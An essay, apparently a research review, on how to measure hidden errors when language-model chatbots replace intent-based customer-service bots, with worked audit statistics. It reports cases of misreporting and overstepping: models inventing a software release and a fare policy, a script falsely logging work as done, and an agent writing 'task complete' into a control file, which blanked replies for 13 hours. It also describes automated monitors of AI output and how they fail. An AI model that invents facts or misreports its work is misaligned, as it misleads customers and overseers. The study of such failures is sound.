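In another case, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing a security setting on his computer. In a third case, the model read a list of research papers and announced the public release of a software version that existed only in an internal log.

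A model doesn't always cause such errors. In the fourth fail-plausible case, the call to the language model failed, and an ordinary script produced a weekly review from leftover headings and recorded that the model had done the work. So a model invented text in only three of the 22 incidents. Most of the others came from mistakes in the surrounding software, such as a job that nobody had added to the schedule.

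The study shows that a language model can hide a technical fault that would otherwise be visible. A bank's chatbot could do the same if its tool for freezing cards returned an error and it told the customer that her card was safe. But the study can't show how often this happens, because Wu excluded visible failures and the collection contains only hidden ones. Similarly, the tests caught almost none of the incidents because a fault that they caught early never became an incident.

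The 70% figure is more informative because it compares ways of finding errors that the tests missed. But it comes from one system whose owner reads its output closely. The owner also classified the incidents, with help from Claude, which had helped build the system and draft the paper. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere.

Wu also examined whether the checks in place at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. They would have fully caught none and given a partial warning for two. For 13 of the 15, checks added afterwards could block at least half of failures of the same kind. Automatic checks therefore share a weakness with lists of intents, because somebody has to foresee each case or learn from it.

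### An attempt to automate the reader

If a person reading the output finds the most errors, a program that reads it might help. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports an attempt to build one for the same assistant. The program uses five fixed rules to check for warning signs, such as an error code in the middle of a digest. If a rule finds one, a language model reads the text and decides whether something is wrong. The model has to quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

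Wu first tested the rules without the language model. They caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but they caught none of four new kinds of failure. This last result is weak evidence about the full program, because Wu had chosen examples that no rule covered and tested them without the language model. It does confirm that the rules catch only the kinds of failure their author has seen before.

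Some failures can't be detected by reading the output at all. Wu labelled 24 incidents by whether a reader of the text could have detected them. Only three were clearly detectable, and five were partly detectable. The other 16, such as a backup that had stopped working, left no sign in the text.

Wu set the rules for judging the program before looking at the results. After a 26-day trial without consequences, it ran for 12 recorded days with the power to lower quality scores and alert the owner. It flagged nothing in either period. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, as undefined (0/0) instead of claiming a perfect record.

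On 18 August, the owner noticed that a digest had invented a reliability label for a source and rated a social-media post too highly. The program was running, but none of its five rules could detect these errors. Wu added a sixth rule the same day. By 5 October, the program had produced another 56 daily records, none with a flag.

By Wu's count, the program itself also failed silently ten times. In one case, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete text and reported that the text had been cut off. In another, its own tests added false entries to its records for about two months. A company that automates its review of a bot also needs to check the automated reviewer, which uses up some of the labour it hoped to save.

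### Steps that stay with fixed rules

One way to limit such failures is to leave some decisions to ordinary software. At the time of the Alibaba experiment, Taobao's customers first used a chatbot that looked up their orders and suggested solutions from a fixed set of actions. If it didn't solve the problem, the customer could reach an employee. The language model only wrote drafts for these employees, who decided whether to use them. Many other companies still use intents or rules, partly because they worry about the risks of generated text.

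The agent in Wu's system once wrote "task complete" notes in a file that it mistook for a notepad. The file controlled the system, and the notes triggered a procedure that emptied every reply, so the user received no answers for 13 hours. Wu then took the decision to write to such files away from the model by making the software intercept any attempt, on the grounds that a model's general file tools shouldn't be able to change anything with a special meaning to the system.

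Neither example involves a company that gave a language model full control and later took that control away, so they are not evidence that companies in general are doing so.

Fixed rules can hide failures too. In Wu's system, 67 of the checks ran no code for months because a program looked for their instructions in the wrong place, yet each check reported a pass every time. Wu found the fault only by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught.

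### Errors that became public

Some undeclared errors become known through legal disputes. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports that Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable. Bajaj argues that nothing in the system checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies before customers saw them. A grounding check like the one Fini recommends might have caught this error.

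The case became public because the passenger acted on the answer and pursued the matter. A passenger who got the same answer but never applied, or gave up after a refusal, would have left no public record. A tribunal decision therefore shows that a chatbot made an error and that the company was held responsible, but not how often the chatbot was wrong.

In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned him. In legal proceedings, other people have a reason to look up the cases, but a customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a lost card usually has nobody to check the answer.

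Bajaj also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional software, although Bajaj calls it an AI failure. It shows that programs without a language model can also produce damaging errors that people trust for years.

Bajaj classifies about 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that people discovered the failure only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. The incidents come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers and companies' own reports. These sources favour harm serious enough for somebody to document, so the 53% can't serve as an estimate of the share of failures that stay hidden in ordinary use. Bajaj also counts all failures of the evaluation system itself as silent by definition,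 which raises the figure.

### Which failures get recorded

In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a selection effect that applies to most of these records. They study gateways, programs that pass requests from an application to several providers of language models. A loud failure, such as a crash, sets off an alert, and engineers investigate and fix it, but a silent failure returns a normal success code and sets off no alert, so it can go unrecorded for a long time.

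In their own tests, Pandey and Singh found a silent failure that mixed up conversations. The software kept all conversation histories in a shared store, where simultaneous requests overwrote each other's entries. The system preserved nearly all context with five conversations at once, but its score for preserving context fell to about 28% with 100. Every request still returned a success code, so Pandey and Singh noticed the failure only because they were measuring whether the conversations stayed coherent.

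Their catalogue has five entries, three loud and two silent. They consider silent failures the most severe, but two cases are too few to establish that. The category for the model's own behaviour, which would include made-up answers, is empty because no report met their requirement for a specific cause that others could verify. Such failures are hard to document, so the lack of entries isn't evidence that they are uncommon.

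The two invented bots show how much this effect could distort a comparison. Suppose that a company records every declared failure but only one undeclared error in ten:

| Per 1,000 rare requests | Old bot | New bot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 600 | 200 |
| Recorded failures | 465 | 65 |
| Actual hidden share | 25% | 75% |
| Hidden share in the records | 3% | 23% |

The company's records would show an 86% fall in failures, when the real fall was 67%. They would also greatly overstate how open both bots were about their failures. If the new bot's errors were harder to notice, the company would record fewer of them, and the improvement would look even larger.

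Wu's collection has the opposite bias, because it leaves out obvious failures. The same system could therefore appear to hide almost none of its failures or all of them, depending on which ones people recorded.

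## What evidence from production would settle the question?

A company replacing an intent-based bot with a language model could settle the question for its own customers. It would run both bots on the same kinds of requests and have people check a random sample of the conversations each bot marked as successful. No published study seems to have done all of this.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment at the company T-Tech, which Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*. T-Tech randomly assigned about 77,000 customers to its rule-based bot and about 77,000 others to a language-model system. But T-Tech limited automation for rare kinds of request, and the published results don't include errors that nobody noticed.

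### Deciding which requests are rare

The company should use past traffic to define its frequency bands before the study starts. If it waited for the results, it could move awkward cases from one band to another, even without meaning to. To set the bands, it might sort a year of past requests by type. Types that each make up at least 1% of requests would form the head, those below 0.1% would form the tail, and the rest would form a middle band. Any type that first appears during the study would go into the tail.

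The old bot's labels are a poor basis for these bands. Its classifier may have labelled the message about a card left in a taxi as a request to lock a card, one of the most common intents, and the company would then count an unusual request as a common one. A better method is to have software group similar messages and people correct the groups. The reviewers should read only the customer's words, because a bad reply from the bot can make a request seem more unusual than it was.

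### Replaying messages and assigning customers

For single messages, the company can replay 1,000 old rare requests through both bots. It restores each customer's account and the help articles to their state at the time, then runs both bots in a test copy of its systems so that neither issues real refunds. It can also use a shadow deployment, in which the new bot answers live messages but customers see only the old bot's replies.

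This is a paired design, in which only the messages that one bot gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, both bots are right on 550, only the new one on 150, only the old one on 50, and neither on 250. The new bot leads by 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. If each bot had answered a different set of 1,000 messages with the same success rates, the margin would be 4.2 points. The company would need about 2.4 times as many messages to reduce the margin to 2.7 points.

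Replay stops being useful once the customer would have to respond to the new bot. If the new bot asks her whether to freeze the card, the old conversation doesn't contain her answer. T-Tech had a similar problem when employees rejected an action the system suggested, because the logs couldn't show what the system would have done next.

A language model could play the customer, but it may not behave like a real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated conversations with an agent at the bank Nubank. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations but only 22% of simulated ones.

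To compare whole conversations, the company therefore has to assign real customers to the two bots at random. It should assign customers rather than conversations, as T-Tech did, so that someone who returns with the same problem gets the same bot and the company can tell which bot failed her. Both bots should also hand customers over to the same group of employees.

### Choosing conversations to check

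A purely random sample would contain few rare requests, so the company should check a larger share of the tail and then correct for this with weights. Suppose a bot handles 70,000 head conversations and 30,000 tail ones, and reviewers check 500 of each. Each head conversation in the sample then represents 140, and each tail conversation represents 60. If reviewers find 15 errors in the head and 45 in the tail, the estimated total is

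15 × 140 + 45 × 60 = 4,800,

or 4.8% of the traffic. Without the weights, the sample would suggest 6%.

In two-phase sampling, researchers collect easily obtained information on everyone and then check some of them more thoroughly. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, used three screening tests on 2,331 women. The researchers sorted the women into eight groups by their combined results, and weighted the 670 who had biopsy results to represent all 2,331. A company could similarly replay messages through an older chatbot and a language model, group the messages by whether the two answers agreed, and check a larger share of the disagreements. It would still have to check some of the agreements, since both bots can be wrong.

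When the number of checks is fixed, giving more of them to small groups makes the overall estimate less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped a model's answers to benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence, then checked some of them to estimate its overall accuracy. With 200 checks split equally among the groups, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 when larger groups got proportionally more checks.

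*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) points out that large weights can also make an estimate unstable. If reviewers check one in 1,000 conversations in a group, a single error they find there counts as 1,000.

One solution is to keep two samples. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, calculates its rates for overall traffic only from a proportional sample, and uses a second sample with extra cases of interest for comparisons that need more data. The company should also use a small pilot to decide how many conversations to check in each band. *CleanScore* (2026) gives the same advice for audits of benchmarks, because choosing the number based on the final results could bias them.

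### What reviewers check

Reviewers shouldn't know which bot handled a conversation, but a scripted reply is easy to tell from a fluent one. One employee could therefore list, in a standard format, what the bot told the customer and what it did. Another could then check the list against the account records and the policy in force that day.

For each conversation, they record whether the outcome was correct, a declared failure or an undeclared error. For each error, they also record how serious it was, who caught it and how long that took. T-Tech's scoring form already separates misinformation with critical consequences from misinformation without them. Bajaj's scheme for classifying incidents includes how many people the failure affected, on a scale from a single request to the general public.

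The company can't make a final decision about who caught an error until the stated period, such as 30 days, is over. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), a Swedish study, found that for about a fifth of the patients harmed by their care, the harm occurred during their stay but was detected only after discharge. But if a reviewer notices that a bot has cancelled the wrong card, the company should correct the mistake immediately and record that only the audit caught it.

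### Why complaints can't give the error rate

A company hears about an error only if someone notices it and reports it, and most customers give no feedback. Customers rated 17% of chats in an experiment at Alibaba's Taobao (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*) and about 15% in the earlier Taobao experiment by Ni and colleagues.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) report in *Reading Between the Lines* that software developers at Google rated only 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant. They add that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

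Counting employees' objections doesn't give the number of errors either. T-Tech's employees rejected 9,370 suggested actions over four days, but an estimated 37% of these were acceptable. Sometimes the employee only wanted a shorter or more polite message.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test, nobody finds the cases that the screening missed, so the screening appears to catch a larger share of cases than it does. The remedy is to give the definitive test to a random sample of patients who screened negative. For a bot, the equivalent is auditing a random sample of the conversations that it marked as successful.

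Suppose a bot marks 20,000 tail conversations as successful, and customers complain about 90 of them, each time with good reason. The complaints show only that at least 90 conversations went wrong. Reviewers then check 400 of the 20,000 at random and find 24 errors, or 6%, which implies about

0.06 × 20,000 = 1,200

errors in total. The 95% interval runs from roughly 810 to 1,750. Complaints therefore revealed about 7.5% of the errors, or between 5% and 11% if we allow for the interval.

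If nobody caught any of the others within the stated period, about 1,110 errors went undetected. If the bot received 25,000 tail requests, including those it admitted it couldn't handle, that is about 44 undetected errors per 1,000 requests.

Rutberg and colleagues got a similar result with real data. Reviewers read 960 randomly chosen patient records and found 271 cases of harm caused by care. Only 17 of these, or 6.3%, were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

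The hospital's staff were willing to file reports, and they submitted 24,834 during the four years. The sample implies about 36,000 cases of harm in that time. These totals do not show that staff reported more than two thirds of the harm, because the reports also covered near misses and other incidents. A company likewise has to match the complaints it receives to individual errors instead of comparing totals.

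An audit of 400 conversations is enough to show that complaints miss most errors, but it is too small for many comparisons between bots. If one bot is wrong in 6% of these conversations and the other in 4%, the company needs to check about 1,900 conversations per bot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if reviewers found no errors in 400 conversations, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 150 errors in 20,000 conversations. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a similar warning about medical studies that contain few missed cases.

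### Which results would support each side

The company should compare the two bots on the gap in correctness between common and rare requests, the number of undetected errors per 1,000 rare requests, and the harm those errors cause. The table shows how to interpret some possible results for the new bot.

| Head-to-tail gap | Undetected errors | Harm weighted by severity | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
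| Smaller | Fewer or level | Less or level | The optimists are right |
| No smaller | More | More | The sceptics are right |
| Smaller | More | More | Both are right |
| Smaller | Fewer | More | Rare requests go better, but the remaining errors are worse |
| No smaller | Fewer | Less | Errors fall, but rare requests don't catch up with common ones |

As before, a smaller gap supports the optimists only if correctness in the tail has improved.

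To weight harm by severity, the company could count a minor error as 1, a moderate one as 10 and a serious one as 100. Suppose the old bot makes 48 minor and 2 moderate undetected errors per 1,000 requests, for a harm score of 68. The new bot makes 26 minor, 3 moderate and 1 serious, for a score of 156. It makes 30 errors instead of 50, but its harm score is more than twice as high. If a serious error counted as only 10, the new bot would score 66 and the two would be almost equal.

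The company therefore has to choose the weights before it sees the results, and it should show how other weights would change them. It also needs a large audit, because a single serious error can reverse the conclusion of a small one.

"Level" needs a definition too. A small study will often find no significant difference between two bots even if one is much worse. The company should decide in advance how large an increase in undetected errors it would accept, such as five more per 1,000 requests. It can then call the bots level only if the 95% interval rules out a larger increase. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field experiment with a sales agent on 85 websites, used limits like this for returns, cancellations, claims and complaints.

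### What could mislead the study

Customers may bring harder requests to a bot once they learn that it can handle them, which would make the better bot look worse in a live trial, though not in a replay. A customer's first message isn't affected because she doesn't yet know which bot she has. The company can therefore analyse first conversations separately and compare later ones within each frequency band.

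The old bot may also do badly because nobody has maintained it. A company may stop adding intents once it decides to replace the bot, although small changes can help a lot. They did at the financial company whose bot began reporting low confidence. The old bot's team should get time to update it before the study, or the company will learn only that the new bot is better than a neglected one.

Reviewers make mistakes in both directions. If they catch a share s of the real errors and wrongly condemn a share a of the correct conversations, then

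true error rate = (rate found − a) / (s − a).

In the worked example, reviewers found errors in 6% of the conversations. If they catch 80% of errors and never flag a correct conversation, the true rate is 7.5%, or 1,500 errors instead of 1,200. If they also flag 1% of correct conversations, the true rate is about 6.3%.

The company can estimate s by having two reviewers check the same conversations separately. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 18, and 15 of them are on both lists. Ben caught 15 of Ana's 20, or 75%, so the 18 he found are probably about 75% of all the errors, which would make the total about 24. Together they found 23, so they probably missed one. But this assumes that they miss errors independently, and a fluent wrong answer might fool both. The reviewers could also use different methods. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* describes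 two teams that used different methods on the same 350 hospital records and then examined every discrepancy.

An automatic judge might not save much of this work, because people still have to check enough of its verdicts to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge on one benchmark. Even under ideal assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings.

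Models can change during the study. Nubank went through ten versions of one agent in 212 days, then developed five versions of its successor in 22 days. At the faster pace, a 32-day trial like T-Tech's would span about seven versions. The company running the study should keep both bots fixed or, if it can't, record the version with every conversation.

The two bots can also affect each other's results because they hand cases to the same employees. Wang and colleagues found that when an AI system took over some of their chats, employees paid more attention to the rest. If the new bot hands over fewer cases, employees will have more time for the old bot's customers too, so the measured difference between the bots will be too small.

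### What existing studies lack

Several companies have already done parts of this study. Analysts read random samples of conversations with intent-based bots in 2019, but they had no language model to compare the bots with.

In published records of agents' runs on simulated tasks, each task has a known correct outcome, but the customers aren't real and no older bot handled the same requests. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in real use that logs which rules and help articles it matched to each request and why it chose its action. Such a log would help a reviewer reconstruct what happened, but someone would still have to decide whether the answer was right.

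In one test on live customers, Nubank replaced the model behind its agent for managing bank cards. The self-service rate, which is the share of sessions that customers complete without asking for a person, rose by 8.8 points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. But like the containment rate, the self-service rate includes customers who believed a wrong answer and left.

Wang and colleagues' experiment, which covered 680,676 chats, compared an AI system under human supervision with employees working alone, not with an older chatbot. The AI system handled only standard problems, which made up less than 10% of chats, so the results are of little use for judging how it handles rare requests. Customers rated those chats much lower, but the share who came back with the same problem within seven days hardly changed. In Ni and colleagues' experiment on the same platform, ratings had risen,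 also with no clear change in repeat contacts.

T-Tech's experiment has most of what these studies lack. It compared a working intent-based bot with a language-model system on real customers. Twelve reviewers each scored 100 randomly sampled chats a day without knowing which system had handled them. Three reviewers scored each chat, and their scores agreed well. Employees spent 16% less time per customer with the language-model system, and the quality scores didn't differ significantly between the two systems.

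That result doesn't settle the dispute, because the system acted only when a second model was confident enough in the proposed step, and otherwise left the decision to an employee. For rare kinds of request with too few examples, T-Tech required an employee to approve every important action. The quality score also combined correct information with things such as greetings and tone, so improved politeness could have hidden an increase in serious misinformation. Employees handled the uncertain cases in one group and the bot's failures in the other, so the scores measure each bot together with its staff.

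To answer the question, T-Tech would have to let both bots handle rare requests without an employee's approval and report undeclared errors separately for each frequency band. It could limit the risk to customers by starting with reversible actions, such as freezing a card, and using replay for the rest.
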